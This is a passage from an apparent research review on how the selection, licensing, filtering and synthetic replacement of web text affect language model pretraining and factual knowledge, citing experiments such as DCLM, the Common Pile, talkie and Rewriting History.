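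The team then made FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier had judged educational. Training the same 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from this subset instead of the full dataset raised its MMLU score from 33% to 37% and its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The model passed 33% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, compared with about 300 billion tokens of Matrix, another public web corpus.

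*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) standardized such comparisons as a contest. Participants start from the same 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, use the same training recipe and evaluate their models on the same 53 tests. The main score, CORE, averages 22 of those tests, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection 100. The group's own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens. Models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 276 billion tokens, scored 48.9 on CORE and 50.8% on MMLU with DCLM-Baseline, compared with 41.9 and 37.3% with FineWeb-Edu. The group then added code and mathematics and trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, which raised the MMLU score to 63.7%. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% after 15 trillion tokens. Good selection made up for most of a nearly sixfold difference in the amount of training text, although the two models also differ in other ways.

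The group also tested whether curated sources improve on web text alone, using models of 1.4 billion parameters. It replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, academic papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange. CORE scores rose from 23.7 to 25.9 when the web text was C4 and from 25.1 to 26.5 when it was RefinedWeb, but fell from 31.1 to 29.9 when it was DCLM-Baseline. On tests of language understanding, curated sources apparently help when the web text is mediocre and can lower scores when it is well chosen. The group says its web-only models are weaker at code and mathematics, and it added sources of both for its final run.

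Later corpora have mostly added material other than ordinary web pages. Nemotron-CC, which Li and colleagues list among the corpora that built on their benchmark or methods, includes rewritten web pages. Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3, adds academic PDFs and code to its web pages, and the K2 Team's mixes also include mathematics and worked answers. Developers seem to no longer expect filtered web pages alone to be enough, though these corpora are weaker evidence about web text than the RefinedWeb and DataComp-LM experiments.

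### How a quality classifier works

Most of DCLM-Baseline's advantage comes from one small program, a quality classifier. Li and colleagues built theirs in three steps.

They began with about 400,000 example documents. Half were positive examples, taken from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The other half were random web pages that had already passed RefinedWeb's simple rules.

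They then trained fastText, a fast and rather crude text classifier, to tell the two halves apart. It learns a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. To score a new page, it averages the weights of everything on the page and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A page of hotel listings would probably score badly, while a page that explains why leaves turn red would probably score well even if the explanation were wrong, because the program doesn't check whether it is true.

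Finally, they scored every page in the pool and kept the top 10%.

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a large language model, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on primary and middle school level because it might otherwise favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model, the classifier, to predict the ratings. It turns a page into a list of numbers that represents its content, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. They kept pages whose score rounded to 3 or more, which held about 9% of FineWeb's tokens.

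Li and colleagues varied the positive examples and the cut-off while keeping the crawl, the model (6.9 billion parameters) and the number of training tokens (138 billion) the same:

| Positive examples | Share of pages kept | CORE | MMLU | All 53 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and "Explain Like I'm Five" | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% | 21.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% | 19.1 |
| Pages that Reddit users linked to | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% | 18.7 |
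| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books (as for GPT-3) | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% | 20.0 |
| Instructions and "Explain Like I'm Five" | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% | 21.5 |
| Instructions and "Explain Like I'm Five" | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% | 20.3 |

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the MMLU column contains little information at this scale, but the CORE column is clearer. A model trained on pages that resemble Wikipedia scored more than five points lower on CORE than one trained on pages that resemble patient explanations, even though all the pages came from the same crawl. Other plausible ways to select for quality also did badly. In smaller models, keeping the pages with the most important incoming links lowered CORE from 27.5 to 26.1. The group also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in choosing training text.

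With the number of training tokens held constant, a narrow slice of the web beat a broader one on most of these tests, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that diversity helps. This method does require developers to collect a very large pool to find that slice, since DCLM-Baseline contains less than 2% of the tokens in its pool. Web text is therefore valuable to search through, even if a model doesn't need to train on all of it.

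Stricter filtering also leaves less text to train on. A 15-trillion-token training run would go through FineWeb-Edu between 11 and 12 times, which by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula is worth about 11 trillion fresh tokens. With a stricter filter, repeating the text would stop helping much sooner, so the best cut-off for a short experiment may be too strict for a full-scale model.

### Do quality filters favour pages that resemble exams?

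Researchers choose filters by the test scores of models trained on the filtered text, and many of the tests are multiple-choice exams. So the chosen filter might just select text that looks like exams, while the model gets no better, or gets worse, at everything else.

There is good evidence that filters shift a model's strengths. FineWeb-Edu has more text than FineWeb on education, history and culture, and less on business, law, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu is better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, while the one trained on FineWeb is better at predicting Reddit, tweets in African American English and the web in general. Penedo and colleagues say they set the filter's cut-off at 3 to balance scores on knowledge tests against scores on tests such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. This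 was necessary because the filter raises scores on one kind of test but lowers them on the other.

The table above gives a smaller hint of the same pattern. Keeping 10% of pages instead of 15% raised CORE by 1.2 points but barely changed the average over all 53 tests. Li and colleagues could not properly measure how much scores vary between repeated runs, so this may be due to chance.

However, the gains don't come just from leaked answers. Li and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for MMLU questions that appeared together with an answer option, deleted the matching text and trained again. The MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, and the HellaSwag score didn't fall. They also found that the model still benefited from later training on instructions, so the classifier doesn't simply give it early practice at answering questions, which post-training would have supplied anyway. The higher exam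 scores seem to reflect real knowledge and reasoning of the kind exams measure. But the model loses some familiarity with how people write when they aren't explaining anything, which standard benchmarks barely measure.

The objection is harder to answer for languages other than English. The RefinedWeb pipeline deliberately discarded about half of the documents in Common Crawl, whatever their quality, because they were not in English. Penedo and colleagues also warn that quality rules on word length or symbols discard too much when developers apply them unchanged to other languages. They avoided quality classifiers in RefinedWeb for fear of adding bias, and they note that lists of banned words can easily block medical and legal pages.

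In the doctoral dissertation *Data as Foundation*, Nguyen (2026) argues that aggressive filters overfit to existing benchmarks and systematically exclude valuable non-English material. Nguyen's experiments used captioned images, and adding translated foreign captions improved models on standard, mostly English-language vision tests. It is uncertain whether the same holds for text, because much of the benefit may have come from the images. A photograph from a Korean website shows things that photographs from American websites don't. Still, Korean text very likely contains something useful that English text lacks, and testing a filter only on English exams would not measure the value of keeping it.

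### Training on noisy text

Filters never remove all the junk, and some of what remains does a good deal of harm. Li and colleagues trained small models on Common Crawl's ready-made text, which includes website menus, and on text they had extracted more carefully from the same pages. The models scored 20.7 on CORE with the ready-made text and 24.1 or 24.5 with the more carefully extracted text, depending on the extractor. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering mainly helps noisy corpora and does little for those that are already clean.

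*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied noise under stricter control by replacing a set share of the training sequences in C4 with random tokens and measuring the loss on clean text. It found signs that noise does more harm than just taking up space, because a model trained on it learns to use earlier random tokens to predict later ones, which is wasted effort. The lost space alone would do little damage, since by the 2022 scaling law, losing 15% of a trillion tokens raises the loss by less than 0.01.

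Their remedy was to warm the model up briefly on 65 million tokens generated by small neural networks with random weights. These tokens look like nonsense but contain patterns over time. A one-billion-parameter model given this warm-up and then trained on text with 15% noise needed 49% fewer tokens of text to reach the final loss of a model trained without the warm-up. Warming up on purely random tokens did almost nothing, and extra C4 text helped only slightly.

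The warm-up also helped when the text was clean, so part of its benefit is unrelated to noise. Random tokens are a crude substitute for spam and broken formatting, so the researchers repeated the test with a 160-million-parameter model on cleaner and dirtier parts of FineWeb, and the gain was larger on the dirtier part. These models are small, but if the result holds in large ones, developers could use looser filters and keep some of the rare but useful pages that strict filters discard. They might also need less web text.

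### Reinforcement learning and the gains of 2025 and 2026

Models improved rapidly in 2025 and 2026, and many people credit reinforcement learning more than additional web text. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program. Its training data are gradable tasks and the model's own attempts at them.

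Disappointment with larger pretraining runs is the first reason to doubt that web text is the main cause of models' capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports from late 2024 that companies were no longer getting enough in return for scaling up pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm those reports because many people found it underwhelming. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue argues that useful public text is running out and that reinforcement learning "bought us reprieve" by drawing on a new kind of data.

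Neither article measures how much of the progress came from each source. The scaling law predicts a small improvement from each further tenfold increase in text, so the disappointing gains from bigger runs are less surprising than they sound. Transformer itself argues that the race to scale up pretraining isn't over. Some of the strongest models of late 2025, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, probably combined larger pretraining runs with more reinforcement learning, so their scores can't be credited to either one alone.

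Pretraining and reinforcement learning also depend on each other. Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct proof if the model sometimes produces one, and most of the model's knowledge of proofs comes from pretraining. This is consistent with the K2 Team's tests of Qwen3.5 9B, in which post-training barely changed the model's MMLU score. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for most of the recent gains on long, checkable tasks such as programming and mathematics, but much less of the gains in general knowledge. To measure each stage's contribution properly, a developer would have to give identical reinforcement learning to two base models that differ only in how much web text they trained on.

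## How well do models do when web text is restricted or replaced?

If web-scraped text is necessary, models trained without it should do clearly worse than comparable models trained with it. Researchers have tested this by training models on openly licensed text, books and newspapers from before 1931, pages from websites that allow AI crawlers, and text written by other models. The results are better than OpenAI's evidence to the House of Lords suggests. Small models trained on openly licensed text roughly match web-trained models of the same size from 2023, and excluding websites that have opted out barely lowers scores on general tests. The openly licensed models are still far behind current ones, but they also trained on far less text, so the missing web pages can explain only part of that gap.

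### Openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1*. They accepted only text that is in the public domain or whose owner lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They left out text written by language models, and sources where people often attach open licences to works they don't own. The collection includes research papers, patents, court opinions, code, parliamentary debates, Wikipedia, books published before 1929 and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

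A good deal of the Common Pile comes from the web, including some from Common Crawl. The team searched 52 crawls for pages with a Creative Commons marker. Because a marker may cover only one photograph on a page, they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where everything was openly licensed. These pages made up 8.7% of the final training mix, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange another 13.5%. The Common Pile therefore tests whether a developer needs unlicensed text, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a developer could do without the web.

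Cleaning and deduplication cut the collection to 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens. To test the text's quality, the team trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The table below shows three of the seven tests included in the averages. In PIQA, the model picks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work.

| Corpus | Kind of text | Average | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
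|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | Open, mostly government documents | 36.2 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 |
| Open License Corpus | Mostly open | 37.3 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 |
| Common Corpus | Open, many languages | 37.6 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 |
| Common Pile, filtered | Open | 40.8 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 |
| The Pile | Curated, partly unlicensed | 39.6 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 |
| OSCAR | Lightly filtered web | 40.9 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 |
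| FineWeb | Filtered web | 43.7 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 |

The Common Pile did better than the other open corpora and about as well as lightly filtered web text, but FineWeb scored 2.9 points higher. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the gap doesn't come from less training. The two corpora are about level on MMLU and school science questions, but FineWeb leads by about eight points on HellaSwag and PIQA. Kandpal and colleagues point to earlier work that found HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports. The Common Pile has few of those, and research papers and patents rarely explain household tasks.

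The comparison slightly disadvantages the Common Pile, because part of its mix is code and none of the seven tests involves programming. But it may also slightly favor the Common Pile, because the mix includes some collections of practice tasks. Without them, the average falls from 40.8 to 40.0.

The team then trained Comma, a model with seven billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. They repeated the better sources up to six times to reach that total, and used only a quarter of the patents. They compared Comma with five models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text. Comma averaged 54.7 over 11 tests, compared with 53.4 for the first version of Meta's LLaMA and 54.5 for OpenLLaMA, the best of the five.

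Comma's small lead comes entirely from the two programming tests. On the other nine, it averages 58.9 and LLaMA averages 59.9. A second version of Comma was trained on the same mix twice, for a total of two trillion tokens. It averaged 57.4 on all 11 tests, between Llama 2 (55.8) and DeepSeekLLM (58.8), which had the same amount of training. This run repeated some sources up to 16 times, so a better-planned run of the same length would probably have scored higher.

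These results show that a developer can build a competent small model, by the standards of 2023, without unlicensed text. They don't refute OpenAI's statement about "leading" models, because the leading model at the time of that statement was GPT-4, which was far better than LLaMA. Comma also scores far below newer models of its own size. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba released in 2025, averages 71.3 on the same 11 tests. It scores 77.0 on MMLU, compared with 42.4 for the first Comma, and 94.5 on one of the programming tests, compared with 36.5 for Comma. But Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 36 times as many as Comma, so this comparison can't separate the effect of unlicensed text from the effect of more text and better methods.

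*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), from the French company Pleias, is larger and differs more from ordinary web data. It contains about two trillion tokens of open text in many languages, much of it from libraries, courts and government archives. In a comparison with FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains, less than 2% of the pages overlapped. A model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on this corpus was about as good as Google's Gemma 3 1B at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones across many languages (79.7% against 79.9%). It did worse at choosing the sensible ending to a short story (52.6% against 59.4%) and at picking the likely cause or effect of an event (54.1% against 59.3%).

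Guessing scores 50% on both of those tests, so the model had learned grammar well but very little common sense. The Common Pile results show roughly the same pattern, although the two companies' models did not have matched training budgets. Langlais and colleagues say that two trillion tokens is enough only for small models.

### Is the problem missing content or a smaller corpus?

The matched runs at 28 billion tokens show that content matters even when the amount of training data is the same. The size of the open corpora matters too, partly because it limits how strictly developers can filter them. Much of the quality of the best web corpora comes from strict selection from an enormous pool. Keeping only the best tenth of the Common Pile's 460 billion tokens would leave 46 billion.

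A rough comparison suggests that models need much more training to reach the same accuracy on openly licensed text than on well-chosen web text. The DataComp-LM group's model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 50.8% on MMLU after 276 billion tokens of carefully selected web text. Comma, which is almost the same size, scored 49.8% after two trillion tokens of open text. The two groups may have run the test somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference in training text. Comma seems to have matched the web-trained models of 2023 partly because their developers had not yet learned to choose web text well. With equal training budgets, a model trained on open text would probably have scored clearly lower than one trained on the best web corpora of 2024.

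In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap with a corpus of only 211 billion tokens that combines openly licensed text with government documents and a large amount of synthetic instructions, worked mathematics and code exercises. They trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on this corpus and about ten others, using the same design and up to 300 billion tokens for each. At the largest size, the MixtureVitae model's average score on ten tests was well above those of the models trained on the Common Pile's training mix and Common Corpus. By the end of training, it had matched or passed the FineWeb-Edu model and come close to the DCLM-Baseline model, but it still scored below the model trained on the high-quality part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC.

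This is impressive for such a small corpus, but it only partly supports the case for licensed text. The corpus includes rewritten pages from Nemotron-CC and some government websites without an open licence, on the argument that using them is fair use. Its advantage is also largest where practice material should help most, such as MMLU, mathematics and programming. On HellaSwag and PIQA, it did no better than the Common Pile and worse than the web corpora.

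Models trained on two quite different open corpora have the same weakness in everyday knowledge, at equal token counts and compute. Missing content is the most likely cause. Adding more openly licensed blogs, recipes and repair guides might fix it, but spending more on training wouldn't. Open text is growing fairly quickly. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

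### Text from before 1931

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report something very close to the "interesting experiment" that OpenAI dismissed, training a model only on old public-domain text. (Radford was also the first author of the GPT-2 paper.) Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931, the current cutoff for the public domain in the United States.

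They also trained a modern counterpart with the same design and the same amount of computation. According to talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, it used the same number of tokens, all from FineWeb. This is one of the best-controlled comparisons available because the two models differ only in their training data.

On average, talkie did worse than its twin, partly because standard tests include questions about things that didn't exist in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic, so a model doesn't need web text to learn English or work with numbers.

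Some of the remaining gap exists because web text is already digital, while the text of these old books comes from software that reads page images and often garbles the words. In separate experiments, models trained on ordinary scanned text learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

Levine and colleagues gave historical and web-trained models a few example Python programs and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models solved far fewer problems, and every correct answer they gave was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

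*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a similar model trained on less text. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.6 passes through 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. It scored 36.1% on HellaSwag, while talkie scored 49.8%. GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019 with 1.55 billion parameters, scored 48.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 65.9%. These models had very different training budgets, so the ranking alone doesn't show how useful the old text was.

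In a second, more informative experiment, Luo and colleagues first removed HellaSwag questions on modern subjects, which hardly changed any model's score. They then had Claude, Anthropic's model, rewrite a sample of the remaining questions in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Talkie scored 52.3% on the rewritten questions, which narrowed its gap with Qwen3-4B from 15 points to less than two.

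Much of the web-trained models' lead on HellaSwag thus comes from familiarity with the way people write now. That familiarity is still an advantage, since users also write that way. But the gap in scores is larger than the gap in what the web-trained and historical models understand about cooking or looking after animals.

The historical models do poorly even on events from their own period. Luo and colleagues asked them about events before their cutoff dates that a modern model could identify. After post-training, talkie gave the right year and correct further details for 34.5% of the events, and the better version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. Web training data probably includes hundreds of later summaries of the same events, whereas writers in 1850 tended to assume that their readers knew what had happened.

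OpenAI's remark seems right about models limited to this kind of text, since a model that can hardly program and knows almost nothing about the world after 1930 wouldn't meet most people's needs. Training at a larger scale may improve general ability, but it can't supply recent facts. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion historical tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The Common Pile is a much stronger alternative. It includes many of the same old books, but public-domain books make up only about 2% of Comma's training mix.

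### Pages from sites that allow AI crawlers

A milder restriction is to keep scraping the web but leave out the sites that object. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of doing this. They filtered FineWeb-Edu to remove pages from sites whose robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut 8% of the tokens. Many owners added the block only after Common Crawl had visited, so older crawls still contain their pages.

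Fan and colleagues call the resulting difference the data compliance gap:

gap = score with the unrestricted corpus − score with the compliant corpus

with the model and the training kept the same. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each corpus. The unrestricted model averaged 42.5 over ten general tests and the compliant one 42.8, so the gap was −0.3. The compliant model's lead is probably luck. It comes from one test, Winogrande, on which the compliant model scored 5.3 points higher. Without Winogrande, the compliant model is 0.3 points behind.

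The team then simulated all news publishers opting out by also removing 1,158 news sites, roughly another 4% of the tokens. The average was 42.6.

Both models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of having a smaller corpus. By the 2022 scaling law, that effect is tiny, since losing 8% of 15 trillion tokens raises the loss by about 0.002.

The gap is small partly because other sites copy the blocked pages. Fan and colleagues found that 0.354% of documents in the unrestricted corpus and 0.267% in the compliant one shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with *New York Times* articles, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Some of it was quotation, and some was whole articles on other people's blogs. The experiment therefore measures the effect of obeying robots.txt. A model trained on none of the newspaper's text might do worse.

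Specialist knowledge is harder to replace than general facts, which appear on thousands of sites. Detailed medical text, for example, is concentrated in a few places. Nine of the largest blocked domains were medical, including WebMD, BioMed Central and the *JAMA* journals, and they held about 10 billion tokens, compared with about one billion for ten large blocked news sites.

To test the effect, the team took a compliant model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without blocked pages from one field:

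| Blocked pages added | Test | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Questions about biomedical research | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Medical | Claims about health and science | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| News | Facts from Reuters articles | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| Mathematics and science | School and college science | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Only the medical pages gave a consistent benefit, of about two points, and the evidence for it is suggestive but thin. When the team repeated this with a model trained on only 90 billion tokens, the medical pages lowered the first score slightly (from 57.4 to 57.0) and raised the second by 0.6. The compliant models also did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to fool a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because blocked scientific sites contain many tables and newspapers help models resist falsehoods.

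The bigger limitation is model size. On four-option questions about facts in *New York Times* articles, the unrestricted model scored 28.9% and the compliant one 27.5%, while guessing would score 25%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 91.7% on the same questions without seeing the articles. Because the unrestricted model had learned almost none of these facts, restricting the training data couldn't lower the score much. The gap could well be wider for large models, which remember more of the rare details that only one or two sites publish.

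Three of the researchers behind this study also led the Swiss project described in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which built language models meant to be fully open and legally compliant. A project like this is useful evidence that developers can work under such rules. But measuring the compliance gap would require comparing the finished model's scores with those of an otherwise identical model trained without the restrictions on web text.

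The result also depends on how many sites opt out and how they do it. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of C4, while robots.txt fully blocks only about 5%. A developer that followed both would lose a far larger share of its corpus than Fan and colleagues removed. Repeating the remaining pages would replace most of the lost volume, but not subjects that had mostly disappeared.

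Models in small languages may lose more when a major publisher withdraws its text, because fewer other sites repeat the same material. In late 2023, Norwegian publishers' organisations asked their government for compensation if developers used their members' works. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) grew out of that dispute and describes a first attempt to measure what copyrighted text contributes to models in Norwegian. An English experiment can't settle the question for small languages, because English has so many substitutes for any one publisher.

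### Synthetic text

Developers can also train on text written by a model, often by rewriting web pages, as in Nemotron-CC. *BeyondWeb* (2025) comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation to developers. It reports that models trained on the company's synthetic text beat models trained on Nemotron-Synth, the strongest synthetic baseline it tested, by 3.1 points at one billion parameters, 2.0 at three billion and 2.6 at eight billion. The models trained on DatologyAI's text had the best score on at least 12 of 14 tests at every size.

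The company has an obvious interest in this result. Even if the result is right, both synthetic corpora derive from web pages, so the comparison measures which rewriting method works better and doesn't test whether a developer can do without the web. Rewriting could still reduce how much web text a developer needs, because several versions of one good page may be more useful than several mediocre pages.

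Other synthetic text isn't based on any particular web page. For example, a developer can have a model write a textbook chapter on photosynthesis from a short instruction. The developer doesn't have to scrape anything, but the model writing the chapter learned about photosynthesis from its own training data, which for nearly all capable models is largely web text. If a new model trained on such chapters does well, that shows that not every developer needs to scrape the web, but not that the field could have reached this point without anyone scraping it.

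Licences don't remove this dependence. Nguyen and colleagues limited the synthetic text in MixtureVitae to text whose source material and generator both had permissive licences. But a model's licence covers only what people may do with the model, which may still have trained on millions of unlicensed pages. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out of the Common Pile because it is legally unsettled whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

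A model that generates training data also passes on its habits. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during post-training, and an earlier version of talkie, whose corpus stopped at 1930, wrote in listicles after this step.

Luo and colleagues tried harder to keep modern text out of TypewriterLM. They built its post-training answers from the words of documents written before 1913, then trained their own historical model to write a matching question for each answer, which gave them 287,860 pairs. The process still relied partly on web-trained models, because Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions as examples and a modern model screened the results. In direct comparisons, the model trained on these pairs won 42% of the time against GPT-1900, a historical model trained on answers that a modern model had written freely.

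Someone could do the same on a larger scale by training a new model on synthetic text generated by Comma. That would properly test whether synthetic text can replace unlicensed web pages. Comma's text would probably be worse than a web-trained generator's, especially on everyday subjects, because Comma is less accurate on them.

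## Does web text make models more factually accurate?

Web text makes models more accurate about facts that many pages repeat, and experiments that add or remove pages confirm this. It helps much less with facts that only one or two pages mention. It also does little to stop a model from guessing about facts it hasn't learned. That depends more on post-training, so a model can learn more facts than other models and still be less trustworthy about the ones it hasn't learned.

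### How a model learns a fact

A base model stores facts in the same parameters it uses for everything else. Training once on the sentence "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou" changes those parameters only slightly, and later text on other subjects changes them again, so the model can partly forget the fact before it next appears in the training data. The model keeps the fact if pages repeat it often enough to offset the forgetting.

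Seeing a fact worded in several ways also makes a model more likely to answer a question that words it in yet another way. A model that has seen only the sentence "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou" may learn to complete it but still fail when a user asks which country has Ouagadougou as its capital. The web is an unusually good source of varied repetition, since travel guides, news reports and school quizzes all mention capital cities.

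*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, found that models answered quiz questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. The team used software to identify the people, places and things in each training document, then counted the documents that mentioned both. The pattern held across several sets of questions, several corpora and models with up to 176 billion parameters. Larger models did better on rarely mentioned facts, but the team estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on those facts.

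A correlation like this could mislead, because well-documented facts may also be easier to guess. The group therefore took some of the questions, removed every document that mentioned both terms from any of them, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. They concluded that the relationship was also causal. But removing that much text also changes the corpus's vocabulary and mix of subjects, so a smaller change would be a cleaner test.

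### Adding and removing pages about chosen facts

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made that smaller change by rerunning short stretches of a model's training. They used the one-billion and seven-billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes the training data in the order the model saw it, along with copies of the model saved during training. The researchers picked facts that the model got wrong in one saved copy, right in the next, and still right much later. They then went back to the earlier copy, swapped some of the documents that came next, and trained it again for 150 or 500 steps.

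The researchers replaced each page about the chosen facts with an unrelated one, nearly always of exactly the same length, so the model trained on the same amount of text with or without those pages. Because two runs on identical data gave slightly different results, they repeated each run three or five times.

They began with simple facts such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens", with the model picking the answer from a list. To block learning, they removed every document that mentioned both Greece and Athens, which affected 0.5% to 4.7% of documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always picking the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they removed every document that mentioned either term, which meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Even then, scores on other facts hardly changed, so the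 model had lost specific knowledge rather than general ability.

To speed up learning, the researchers took documents that mentioned both terms from the next stretch of training and used them earlier. Accuracy rose in every case but never reached 100%.

Exam questions are harder to match to documents because many don't name a particular person or place, so the researchers used a keyword search to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question. The table gives the percentage of chosen questions that the model got right. The model would normally have learned the questions in the "removed" columns in that stretch, and those in the "added" columns in the next.

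| Test | Model | Original text | Relevant documents removed | Original text | Relevant documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 21.3 | 29.1 |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8 | 46.8 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 1B | 88.7 | 70.2 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 7B | 78.0 | 65.3 | 14.9 | 34.5 |
| SciQ (science) | 1B | 89.8 | 48.3 | 20.4 | 47.1 |
| SciQ (science) | 7B | 80.6 | 50.6 | 11.9 | 59.4 |

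Always choosing the most common answer scores 25% to 28%. The effects are large, but the model often failed to learn the answer when documents were added, and often learned it even when they were removed. With a second search method, which compares meanings instead of keywords, adding documents to the smaller model lowered its OpenBookQA score from 15.2% to 13.6%. That drop is within the noise, but it gives no evidence that the model learned from the added documents.

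Imprecise searching probably explains some of the failures. The researchers used GPT-5 to check a sample of the matched documents, and it rated only 10% to 61% of them as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method. For example, a page can mention Greece and Athens without stating that Athens is the capital of Greece. The model may also have partly learned a fact from earlier text, or inferred it from several pages that never state it directly.

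This is the best evidence here that pages about a fact cause a model to learn it, beyond any benefit from having more text. But it comes from the first few thousand steps of training, when models pick up common facts, and some of the results are based on about 50 questions. The results might differ for a fact that appears on only two pages in the whole corpus.

### Limited storage and junk text

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that language models can store at most about two bits of knowledge per parameter. They trained models on artificial datasets of simple facts, so they knew exactly how much information each dataset contained. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and a birthday without the year takes about 8.5 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 365). A model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, enough for about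 1.6 billion birthdays if the names took up no room. They estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

Even a fairly small model has room for an encyclopedia, but its web training data also includes junk. The pretraining loss counts every token equally, so learning a product code from a dead online shop lowers the loss in the same way as learning the boiling point of ethanol. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the ratio of useful text to junk affects how much knowledge a model stores. More web text can therefore crowd out facts as well as supply them, particularly in small models, which gives developers a reason to filter out junk even when it is true.

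Putting the name of the source site, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each training document significantly increased the amount of knowledge the models stored. Without any labels marking sites as good or bad, the models learned from the text which sites were rich in facts and used more of their capacity for those. Crawlers already record each page's address, so developers can keep this information with almost no extra effort. If the result carries over from artificial facts to real pages, labelling sources could reduce the harm from junk and make it safer to keep the rare pages that strict filters discard.

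### Little-known books

A single source should matter most for rare facts, and there is some evidence of this from books. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) studied Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. They gave leading models passages from nearly 13,000 books, some in the collection and some not, and asked them to fill in a character's missing name. The models did better on books in the collection, and the difference was larger for less popular books.

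This makes sense because reviews, summaries and fan sites already repeat the plot of a famous novel, so its full text adds little. For an obscure novel, the pirated copy may be almost the only source of information about the plot.

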